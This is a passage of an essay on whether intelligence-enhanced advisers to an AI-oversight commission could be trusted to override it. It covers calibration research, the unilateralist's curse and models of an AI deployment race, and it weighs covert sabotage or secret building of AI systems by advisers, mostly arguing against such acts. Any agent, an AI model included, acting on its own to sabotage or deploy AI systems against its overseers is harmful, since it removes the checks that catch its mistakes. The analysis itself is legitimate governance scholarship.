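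Yudkowsky and Soares hope that making people more intelligent would also make their confidence more reliable. *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares human engineers to alchemists, who reliably mistook the feeling of having found the secret of making gold for actual knowledge. Scientists often cling to a favourite theory until reality has contradicted it many times. But Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a mind can do without the repeated contradiction. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were finding reasons for what they already wanted to believe, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they might not be systematically overconfident, even in unfamiliar fields.

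Einstein is a mixed example. After general relativity, he worked unsuccessfully on a unified field theory for about thirty years, and he never accepted quantum mechanics as a complete theory.

Benson-Tilsen worries that enhanced people would trust themselves too much, even about breaking norms, which is a reason to doubt their confidence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* attributes this risk partly to selection, since people who choose enhancement for themselves may already be less humble and more reckless than average. Enhancement might also raise what IQ tests measure without increasing wisdom, which Benson-Tilsen compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

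Both predictions could be true of the same person. An adviser might be well calibrated about proofs, where mistakes eventually come to light, but badly calibrated about breaking norms, where mistakes seldom come to light. Yudkowsky, too, has recommended rules against trusting one's own justifications for breaking norms.

### Intelligence and myside bias

Nobody can test enhanced people, but psychologists have studied whether more intelligent people within the ordinary range are less biased. The bias closest to rationalising is myside bias, the tendency to produce and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A review by Stanovich, West and Toplak, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), found that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence, with a correlation of zero in several experiments.

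In one experiment, Stanovich and West told some students that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told other students the same about the Ford Explorer and asked whether Germany should ban it. About 78% said the United States should ban the German car, but only 51% said Germany should ban the Ford Explorer. The gap was as large among students above the median in intelligence as among those below it. Two other experiments by Stanovich and West, with more than 1,400 students in total according to The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*, looked at beliefs that people already held, such as smokers' doubts about second-hand smoke. The more intelligent group was not less biased on any of the 15 topics.

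Intelligence does help when experimenters explicitly tell people to set their beliefs aside, for instance to judge whether an argument is logically valid even though its conclusion is absurd. Stanovich, West and Toplak conclude that intelligence gives people the mental power to override a belief but does not make them realise that they need to. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports a similar pattern for several other classic errors, including anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. This matters for the self-correction claim because Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to *notice* their rationalising, which is the step where intelligence seems to help least. A commission could therefore take the simple step of ordering its advisers to write the best case against their own recommendation, instead of hoping that they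 will think of it.

### The motivated-numeracy experiment

Some researchers argue that ability makes bias worse, because a clever person is better at finding reasons for what they already believe. The best-known evidence comes from Kahan, Dawson and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a table of results from an invented experiment. For some people the table showed whether a cream had helped patients with a rash, and for others the same numbers showed whether crime had fallen in cities that banned concealed handguns. To answer correctly, people had to compare the ratio of good to bad outcomes in two groups, and the researchers chose numbers so that the two usual shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

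Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of data. The problem was hard, and 59% got it wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% read the table correctly when it was about skin cream, but only 57% when it was about guns. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. The researchers' explanation is that numerate people, like everyone else, accepted the easy wrong answer if they liked it, and did the arithmetic only if they disliked it. The 20-point difference between the gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the data fit anything from a trivial effect (4 points) to a very large one (36 points).

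Most attempts to repeat the result have failed. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people interpreted the data to suit their politics, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. Gelman (2018), in *Dan Kahan tells this story*, reproduced an email in which Kahan objected that their sample was smaller and less varied. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* tested 746 people with a question about immigration. It did report a motivated-numeracy effect, but no greater polarisation among the highly numerate.

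Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a study to meet Kahan's objection. They tested 2,355 people on five political topics, using a panel that represents the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On guns, the original study's topic, less numerate people showed the larger bias, the reverse of the original finding, though this could be due to chance. The researchers counted one earlier independent team that had reproduced the original finding, six that had failed to and three that had mixed results.

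There is therefore only weak evidence that a cleverer adviser would be more biased. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that numerate people were better at judging two invented studies evenly, though it could not determine whether their remaining errors favoured their own opinions less. The evidence that intelligence removes bias is no stronger. In the large American sample, able people were right more often but still favoured their own side. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, likewise found in a German sample of 1,359 that ideological bias was distinct from education and political knowledge. An enhanced adviser with the same bias would deserve more trust than a decider on most questions, but less trust than their general record suggests on the questions they care about most.

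Kahan's explanation also gives a reason to expect some difference between voters and advisers. A voter who is wrong about gun control suffers no harm from the mistake but may lose friends by changing sides, so going along with the group can make sense. An adviser's mistake may kill people, which gives the adviser a strong motive to get the answer right. But if enhanced people form a close community with a shared position on AI, an adviser who adopts the commission's view may lose friends too.

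### How well experts know what they know

Calibration can be measured by asking people for probabilities and comparing them with what happens. The largest body of data comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) studied 743 volunteers who spent two years forecasting events such as a North Korean nuclear test. On an average day, 75% of a forecaster's estimates were on the right side of 50%. More intelligent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was 0.22, so measured intelligence accounted for only about 5% of the variance in accuracy.

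*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined almost half a million forecasts that 2,860 people made in one tournament over three years. The forecasters were very well calibrated on average, with 65.4% confidence and 63.3% accuracy. They were more overconfident at the top of the scale, where events they called 95% likely happened 90% of the time and events they called certain happened 84% of the time. Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them long before the question closed.

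The forecasters' opinions of their own expertise barely predicted their accuracy or calibration, and more years of experience did not improve their calibration. One hour of training in probability, however, cut overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 points among people working alone and from 2.8 to 0.7 points among people in teams. On average, the forecasters rated themselves as less expert than their rivals, yet they still overestimated their chance of being right.

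These results show that ordinary people can learn good calibration, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Every question had a closing date and a clear answer, the forecasters gave numbers, and the organisers regularly told them their scores. Moore and colleagues contrast these forecasters with the political experts in an earlier long-term study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Those experts had no such feedback, training or reward for accuracy, and they stayed overconfident. An enhanced adviser who says that an alignment scheme will fail is closer to Tetlock's experts, because if the commission rejects the scheme, nobody will find out whether the adviser was right. A commission could still train its advisers and score them on the questions that do get answered, but it would have to guess how far a good score on those carries over to the others.

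### Beyond the ordinary range

Fifty IQ points is a little over three standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.22, a straight-line extrapolation predicts that a gain of this size would improve accuracy by about 0.7 standard deviations. The enhanced adviser would then forecast better than roughly three-quarters of the volunteers, which is a good result but gives little reason to overrule a government.

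That figure could be far too low. The volunteers were already clever, with scores on one reasoning test close to the average for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When everyone in a sample is clever, the effect of intelligence looks smaller than it is. The tests also have low ceilings. Between 86% and 93% of the forecasters answered each of the three numeracy questions correctly, so the questions could hardly separate the able from the very able. Effects may also appear only above a threshold. In the skin-cream problem, numeracy began to help noticeably only between the 75th and the 90th percentile. A researcher who tested only the lower three-quarters of the population might have concluded that numeracy was useless for the task. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect predicting another such threshold, for self-correction, at a level that no study has reached.

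The extrapolation could also overestimate how reliable enhanced people's confidence would be. Enhancement may bring other changes, such as an isolated childhood, and Benson-Tilsen notes that nobody understands the highest levels of human ability well. Enhanced people would also work on harder problems, and a commission would consult them on questions that are hard even for them, which leave more room for bias than easy ones.

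On present evidence, enhancement would probably make advisers more accurate, but whether it would make them better calibrated is an open question. A commission would do well to measure each adviser's calibration before relying on it.

### What disagreement should do to confidence

In the off-switch model, a refusal lowered the adviser's confidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about people who treat each other's opinions as evidence in this way. Suppose two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has any private evidence, then learn different things and update by the rules of probability. If their new probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

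The theorem works because each person's opinion gives the other information. If the adviser says 95% and the decider still says 30%, the adviser learns that the decider has evidence strong enough to support 30% even after hearing the adviser's figure, and the decider learns the same about the adviser. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that if two such people have finitely many possible pieces of evidence and keep announcing their revised figures, they will agree after a finite number of rounds. They may agree on the adviser's figure, the decider's, or some other figure, which need not be halfway between the two.

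The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that adviser and decider start from the same prior, reason without mistakes, and know this about each other. A commission that cannot follow a proof will not update on it correctly, and one that suspects the adviser of shading the advice will not take the adviser's figure at face value. When honest people still disagree after a long exchange, at least one assumption has failed. The theorem does not show which, and each side will be tempted to blame the other's reasoning.

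Philosophers have looked for a rule that imperfect people can use when they disagree. In 2007, Adam Elga proposed that people who discover a disagreement should be as confident in their view as they would have been, beforehand, of being right in a disagreement of that kind. Two equally good judges should each drop to 50%, while a better judge may stay above 50% by an amount that depends on how much better they are. The same year, David Christensen gave the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different shares, $43 and $45. If both have been equally reliable in the past, neither should be confident in their own figure. Christensen added that a person's reasons for discounting the other's view must be independent of the disputed reasoning. "I worked it out and got $43, so my friend must have slipped" does not count, because the friend can argue the same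 way from $45.

Thomas Kelly objected that this ignores the evidence. If one friend did the sum correctly, that friend has a good reason, which the other lacks, to believe the answer is $43, and shouldn't have to give up that belief. This may be true, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether they did the sum correctly.

Elga saw a more serious difficulty in tangled disputes, where people disagree about many connected questions and each side has come to think the other unreliable on all of them. An adviser who believes the commission is wrong about this scheme probably also thinks it was wrong about the last two, and about how to test AI systems in general. If the adviser sets aside everything in dispute, there may be too little left to estimate how reliable the commission is. A scored record of how both the deciders and the advisers did on settled questions would provide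 the kind of independent evidence Christensen asks for.

### One adviser against five deciders

Suppose such records exist. On yes-or-no questions the adviser is right 95% of the time and each decider 75%, about the rate of the average forecaster in the tournament. Their errors are independent, and neither answer is likelier at the start. Before hearing from anyone, the adviser has odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, of being right. A decider is three times as likely to disagree with a wrong adviser as with a right one, so each disagreement divides the odds by three. With *n* deciders against the adviser and none in favour, the odds are

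19 / 3ⁿ.

With one dissenter, the odds that the adviser is right are 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86%. The probability falls to 68% with two dissenters, 41% with three, 19% with four and about 7% if all five disagree. That last figure is below the 11% confidence at which the earlier threshold formula would allow an adviser with much to gain and little to lose to sabotage a system.

Independence does most of the work here. Five independent deciders all make the same mistake about once in a thousand questions. If they have all relied on the same faulty briefing, they make it together one time in four. Let *c* be the chance that the five are repeating a single source that is right 75% of the time, and otherwise let them judge independently. The adviser's odds become

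19 × [0.25*c* + 0.25⁵(1 − *c*)] / [0.75*c* + 0.75⁵(1 − *c*)].

| Chance that all five rely on one source | Probability that the adviser is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 86% |

The probability that the adviser is right rises quickly with the chance that the deciders share a common source, because one shared mistake is much more likely than five separate ones. A one-in-ten chance of a common source is enough to make the adviser more likely to be right than the deciders.

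The lower rows are more realistic for a real commission, whose members read the same papers, question the same witnesses and talk to one another before they vote. Their voting record offers a rough check. Five independent judges who are each right 75% of the time would be unanimous on about 24% of questions, so a commission that is unanimous on nearly all of them is probably giving something closer to one opinion than five, though easy questions also produce unanimity. Talking can still help. In the forecasting tournament, people who worked in teams were slightly more accurate than people who worked alone, but the more the deciders learn from one another, the less their number counts as evidence.

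The result also depends on how accurate the adviser and the deciders are, which varies with the question. On a technical point where the deciders do no better than chance, even five dissenters leave the adviser at 95%. On whether a member government will abandon a treaty, a decider with secret reports may be right 90% of the time, and disagreement from that one person lowers the adviser to 68%. The adviser's 95% is the least secure of these figures. If the adviser is as overconfident as the tournament forecasters and is really right 90% of the time, one dissenter who is right 75% of the time lowers the figure to 75%. An adviser who feels certain but, like those forecasters, is right 84% of the time should fall to 64% after the same disagreement. That adviser's own estimate would stay at 100%, because no amount of disagreement can change a probability of 100%.

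The argument about shared sources also applies to the adviser's allies. If a second enhanced adviser with the same record independently agrees with the first, the chance that they are right against five independent deciders rises from 7% to 60%. But Benson-Tilsen expects that a close community of enhanced people might make the same mistakes, and if the two advisers had the same teachers and the same fears, the second opinion may add almost nothing. An adviser who counts five deciders as one opinion has to count agreeing colleagues the same way. Few will do this unprompted, because people judge arguments in their own favour. A commission can make it harder to avoid by having advisers and deciders separately write down their verdicts and reasons before anyone discusses the question.

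## The unilateralist's curse

An institution would probably employ several enhanced advisers, and any one of them might be able to plant a fault in a system or publish a secret. If they disagree about whether to do it, the adviser most in favour decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, they will take harmful steps too often, even if none is selfish or biased.

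In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people defend against such a weapon, or help somebody build one. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. The paper's clearest historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two brought from England, reportedly remarking that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

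### How the curse works

Suppose *N* people can each take a certain step whose true value to everyone is *V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Nobody knows *V*, so each person forms an estimate, equal to *V* plus a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative.

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. One person avoids taking a harmful step if their error is smaller than −*V*, which has probability *F*(−*V*). All *N* people avoid it with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one of them takes the harmful step is

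1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. If the step's true value is −1, one person takes it by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that somebody takes it is 50% with four people and 58% with five. Each person's judgment is as good as before, but more people means more chances of a large error.

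The opposite mistake, failing to take a good step, is rare. If the step is worth +1, a group of five fails to take it only when all five underestimate it enough to decide against it, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. When companies bid for an oil field, the average of their estimates may be about right, but the company with the highest estimate usually wins and pays too much. The more bidders there are, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the true value. The statistics are the same for the unilateralist's curse, although the people in this model want what is best for everyone rather than a profit for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues contrast the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent judges becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each judge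 is right more than half the time. Unilateral action loses this benefit because the member with the most extreme estimate can act without a majority.

The curse does most harm when nobody can undo the unilateral action. If people can undo it, they still waste effort on repairs, and one adviser may keep planting faults that another keeps removing.

### Why better judgment may not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares want to choose visibly altruistic people for enhancement. That would help against a power grab but not against the curse, because everyone in the model is already altruistic. More accurate judgment does help against the curse. Nobody knows how much enhancement would reduce people's errors, but the formula shows what would happen if it halved them.

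| People able to act | Chance that someone takes a step worth −1, with ordinary errors | The same, with errors half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% |

Halving the errors cuts the chance that at least one of five people takes the harmful step from 58% to 11%. But a group of thirty of these better judges is as likely to include someone who takes it as a group of four ordinary people. This is awkward for the enhancement proposal, under which a large number of enhanced researchers would ideally work for years or decades. They would also face the choice more than once. If five of the better judges considered ten separate harmful steps of this size, there would be a 68% chance that somebody took at least one of them.

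These figures assume independent errors, but a cohort with the same teachers, methods and fears would share some mistakes. Suppose half the variance of each adviser's error comes from a component they all share. The chance that at least one of the thirty acts then falls from 50% to about 24%. If they share the whole error, they all make the same decision, and the chance falls to 2%, the same as for a single adviser.

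Shared errors weaken the curse but make it harder to correct. When five people with independent errors vote on the step, a majority wrongly approves it only 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one of them would take it alone. If all five always make the same error, both chances are 16%. A close community of enhanced advisers might therefore produce fewer lone saboteurs, but a vote among its members would be a poor check on those it did produce.

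The curse works in reverse when one person can block a step that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, who could return from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. They also mention the veto held by each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, describes a unanimity rule as the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic member decides. If the commission approves a system only when five advisers with ordinary errors all sign, it has a 58% chance of rejecting a system worth +1. With thirty of the better judges, it will reject that system half the time. An adviser who secretly sabotages an approved system is using a veto that nobody granted, so the curse applies to overly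 cautious advisers as well as rash ones.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people who can act alone for the common good, or block a step alone, should do so less often, by just enough to cancel the curse's bias. They can comply by sharing what they know before anyone decides, by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they take it, or by letting the group decide while keeping their own opinion.

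Sharing evidence and reasoning is the natural first step, but real people, unlike those in Aumann's theorem, often still disagree after hearing everything. Those able to act may also not know who else can. In the HIV case, explaining the discovery to more people would partly release it. An adviser considering sabotage also can't tell colleagues about the plan without exposing it or turning it into a conspiracy.

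Advisers can each adopt a stricter threshold for acting without communicating. An adviser's step makes a difference only if nobody else takes it, so the adviser should ask how good the step would be if every colleague had considered it and held back. Careful bidders reason the same way when they bid less than their own estimate of an item's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true values of possible steps follow a bell curve centred on zero and are as widely spread as the errors in people's estimates. If only one person can act, that person should act on any positive estimate. If two people can act, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, only on one above about 1.

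The thresholds can also be stated as how sure each person should be, judging by their own evidence alone, that the step is good before they take it. A single person should be more than 50% sure, each of two people about 65% sure, and each of four about 76% sure. If four people follow this rule, the chance that one of them takes a step worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, but they miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, which they would otherwise almost never do. These figures leave out the harm from the breach itself, which would raise the thresholds further.

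*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* goes further and argues that the curse in its full form affects only people who act naively on their own impressions. The essay applies a result about juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Suppose fifteen people each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a step is good, and good and harmful steps are equally common. If fourteen of them would act whenever they had a favourable impression, and none has acted, that is overwhelming evidence that the step is harmful, and the fifteenth should not act either. But if everybody reasons like this, nobody acts whatever they think, so the others' inaction is no longer evidence and each person is back to relying on their own impression.

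They can escape this circle if each person acts on a favourable impression only some of the time, in this case about 15%. Armstrong proved that if identical people with the same aims cannot communicate, the best strategy for all of them to adopt is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can improve the result by changing strategy alone. This strategy still does poorly compared with a vote, as the figures for these fifteen people show.

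| Rule | Harmful step taken | Good step missed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on a favourable impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Everyone acts on a favourable impression about 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One person decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| A majority decides | 2% | 2% |

Letting one arbitrarily chosen person decide for everyone leads to fewer mistakes overall than careful private reasoning by each person. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person may act does nearly as well as the best personal thresholds for acting.

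It is also uncertain whether enhanced advisers would correct themselves without prompting. In an experiment reported in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments* (Casari, Ham and Kagel, 2006), groups of six students bid for an item of unknown value. Each saw a private figure within $15 of that value, and had to bid at least $10.71 below the figure to avoid losing money on average. Students with below-median scores on university entrance tests overbid the most, and still lost money on average after gaining experience. But students with very high scores did not do exceptionally well. Ability seems to have protected students from the worst mistakes without making them unusually good at avoiding the winner's curse.

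Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015) found in *Bayesian Updating and Non-Probabilistic Reasoning* that skill at updating probabilities and skill at other kinds of reasoning both helped people correct for the winner's curse. Changing the auction's format also helped. A clock showed a falling price until somebody accepted it, which gave bidders a cue to consider what it meant that nobody else had accepted yet. A commission could give its advisers a similar cue by training them to ask why none of their colleagues has already acted.

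The remaining option is deference, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They suggest that people follow existing laws and institutions where these prevent unilateral action, or otherwise hold a majority vote and accept the result. If a vote is impossible, each person should act only if they think a majority would approve. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so an imagined vote is weaker protection than a real one. Bostrom and colleagues give an example of a group creating its own procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines.

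The advisory arrangement is the kind of institution Bostrom and colleagues have in mind, and following it would lift the curse among the advisers but not among governments. If two countries had separate commissions, the one that judged a dangerous system more favorably would approve it, and advisers who deferred to their own commission would do nothing to prevent this. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that existing institutions can be biased, in which case deferring to them replaces random errors with systematic ones.

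### Whose views should count

Bostrom and colleagues usually imagine a vote among the people able to take the step, partly because those people are often easy to identify. This could be a bad choice for a commission. If thirty advisers had access to a system and sixteen voted to sabotage it, the vote would permit the sabotage, and the commission would be overruled by a majority of its own staff. The curse is a reason to defer to *some* group, but it does not show that the group should be the deciders.

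There are good reasons to give a vote to more people than those able to act. Two of the three people able to take a step may favour it while nearly all of the millions it will affect oppose it. Who is able to act also depends partly on what people already believe. Someone who thought a technology reckless may never have learned to use it, so a vote among those who can use it leaves out many of its opponents. Likewise, people who distrust enhancement or AI will be rare among enhanced advisers on AI.

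The case for a smaller group rests on knowledge and good faith. It may be right to count only people competent to judge the step, though an adviser who applied that test could easily disqualify the whole commission. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that someone who means to go ahead whatever the vote should have a say, because that person isn't giving up any freedom to act, as the other voters are. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), they noted that outsiders cannot judge the release of a dangerous secret without learning it, and suggested that insiders could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. This is a weak restraint on an enhanced adviser, who will probably imagine that a public able to follow the reasoning would agree.

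A commission avoids some of these difficulties. Its members can be told secrets that the public cannot, and the governments that appoint them can represent, however imperfectly, the people who will bear the consequences. This gives an adviser a reason to defer to the commission even if its members are not better judges.

### Does history favour unilateral action?

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that history would have gone better if everyone had conformed, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, and most of their contemporaries opposed them. In the 2013 version they admitted that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them.

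"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several explanations for why unilateral action seems to have worked out well in the past. People may remember the unilateral acts that succeeded better than those that failed. They may have deferred to authority too much, so the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Or humanity may have been lucky, because thousands of separate gambles on new ideas may have amounted to one large gamble on science, which happened to succeed. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, and people still defer too much, removing only the curse would make things worse.

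In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein draws a stronger conclusion from the same history. The examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Hornbein argues that social pressure, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but thinks people there already understand the dangers, and that anyone who wants to stop a step should point to the specific harm it would do.

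Some of the celebrated cases are unlike the advisory one. Galileo argued openly for a theory that others could examine and reject, which the advisory arrangement would also allow. Tubman defied slaveholders, not well-meaning colleagues who judged the common good differently. Still, a list of successes and failures can't settle which rule is right, because that depends on what is at stake.

An economic model gives a more exact test. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared an organisation in which either of two reviewers can approve a project with one in which both must. The first accepts more bad projects and the second rejects more good ones. Let *a* be the share of projects that are good, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a bad one. If a reviewer approves good projects with probability *p* and bad ones with probability *q*, letting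 either reviewer approve is better when

*aGp*(1 − *p*) > (1 − *a*)*Lq*(1 − *q*).

Whether one reviewer's approval should be enough depends on whether projects that divide the two reviewers are worth accepting on average. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time about good and bad projects alike, and only one project in ten is good. If a good project gains 50 and a bad one loses 1, a project that divides them has an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 0.9, so one approval should be enough. If a bad project loses 1,000, the expected loss rises to 900, and both reviewers should have to agree.

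New scientific ideas mostly resemble the first case, since a wrong theory usually does little harm and a right one may be very valuable. Building a forbidden AI system resembles the second. Hornbein may therefore be right about most of history, but that would not justify an adviser in building the system in secret.

The same reasoning gives some support to an adviser who wants to stop a system. If approving a bad system would be fatal and delaying a good one would do little harm, a single objection should be enough to stop approval. A commission could formally allow any adviser to delay an approval while it reviews the system again. This would not be unilateral action, since the deciders would have consented to it. But thirty advisers would use the power often, and the commission would need a way to end the delay.

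### Institutions and shared aims

Society may already protect itself against the curse in many areas, since individuals can safely be overoptimistic if somebody else can stop them later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials should catch them. Entrepreneurs can likewise pursue ideas that most people think worthless, because markets weed out the failures.

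Armstrong makes exceptions for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI falls under all three. In the advisory case, a commission with the power to halt development would fill part of the regulatory gap, but only if advisers submit their proposals to it. The chemist hands the drug to people who can reject it, whereas an adviser who secretly builds or sabotages a system bypasses the people who could correct the mistake.

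The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, but commenters on Hornbein's essay object that people often don't. If the people who hold back are protecting their careers or hiding their own misconduct, their inaction is not evidence that acting would harm the public. One commenter makes this point about the officials who did not leak the Pentagon Papers, many of whom had taken part in what the papers revealed.

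This objection limits the argument, but it is also convenient for an adviser who wants to ignore the commission, because deciding that opponents are corrupt is easier than counting their disagreement as evidence. The objection is much weaker among the advisers themselves. If they all joined to prevent the same catastrophe, they come close to satisfying the model's assumption, and an adviser who is alone in wanting to act should give the others' restraint a good deal of weight.

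### When conformity weakens judgment

"Comply in action, defy in thought" assumes that an institution can discourage independent action without discouraging independent thinking. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. To stay able to judge an established practice, people have to keep questioning it while it still seems to work. Their colleagues can't see their motives, so they can't tell whether the questions come from diligence or hostility.

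Suppose hostile members ask ten awkward questions a year. If conscientious members also ask ten, each question has a 50% chance of coming from a hostile member. If conscientious members ask ninety, the chance is 10%. When questions are rare, people who ask them look suspicious and lose cooperation, so fewer people keep asking, whereas when questions are common, people can ask them with little penalty. The same wish for approval can keep questions rare or keep them common. A commission that treated every challenge as a step towards sabotage might end up with advisers who no longer formed independent opinions.

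Removing the penalties would not repair this quickly. In Galindo-Silva's model, protecting dissent immediately frees people who already have independent judgment to act on it, but the group gains more such people only as members are replaced or occasionally get a chance to change their habits. In the worked example, where one member in twenty reconsiders in each period, active support for independent judgment must last three periods to make recovery possible and four to guarantee it.

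More independent action does not immediately help every group. Suppose that following the routine loses 5, a correct departure from it gains 10, and a mistaken departure loses 30. Protecting dissent then helps immediately only if the dissenters are right more than 62.5% of the time. In a group that has long punished independent thinking, they may be right less often than that.

The model fits an anonymous crowd better than a small panel. Galindo-Silva notes that when people's personal records are known, colleagues can more easily tell conscientious critics from hostile ones. A commission can also make questioning compulsory, for instance by having every adviser explain how an approved plan might fail. Because everyone has to do it, raising a question reveals nothing about an adviser's motives, so the commission could punish sabotage severely and still hear objections.

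### Fear of catastrophe and the race to act first

One might expect people who greatly fear a catastrophe to be the most cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which this fails. Two players are developing an AI system so powerful that the first to deploy it takes the whole prize, *V*. Deployment costs *I*. The system is safe with probability *q*, and if it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss of *D*, no matter who deployed it. Deploying first is worth

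*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*,

while waiting as the other player deploys is worth −(1 − *q*)*D*. The difference is *qV* − *I*, and *D* has disappeared. A player will therefore deploy whenever the prize exceeds *I*/*q*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Fear makes matters worse if a player thinks its own system is safer than the rival's. Let *r* be the lower probability that the rival's system is safe. Deploying first now has an extra benefit of *D*(*q* − *r*), which Tan calls the "saviour premium", and the player deploys whenever the prize exceeds

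[*I* − *D*(*q* − *r*)] / *q*.

Suppose deployment costs 10, and the player thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and the rival's 50%. If a catastrophe would cause no loss, the player needs a prize of about 17 to deploy. If the loss would be 50, a prize of about 8 is enough, and if it would be 100, the player will deploy without a prize.

Tan presents this result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but with a different cause. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, people act too often because of random errors, even without a race. In Tan's model, each player expects the other to go ahead, so a player who believes they are the more careful one sees waiting as irresponsible. Both players can believe this, though at most one can be right. Enhanced advisers would be especially prone to this belief, since the argument for employing them is that they would do this work more safely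 than other people.

The result depends on the assumption that someone will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting keeps the peace and a greater potential loss makes a first strike less attractive. A trusted halt on AI development works the same way. If waiting means that nobody deploys, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds [*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*]/*q*, which rises with *D*. With the same figures and a possible loss of 100, an adviser who trusts the halt would need a prize of about 83 before deploying a forbidden system, while one who expects a less careful rival to break the halt would need no prize at all. A credible rumour of a secret project could therefore lead a cautious adviser to start another.

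## Why less able people may keep the right to decide

Most of the objections so far to acting alone depend on the chance that the adviser is mistaken. Suppose instead that the adviser is right. The commission is about to approve an AI system whose alignment scheme will fail, and the adviser understands why, though none of the commissioners can. Several political philosophers argue that even then, being right does not entitle the adviser to the final say.

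### "What makes you boss?"

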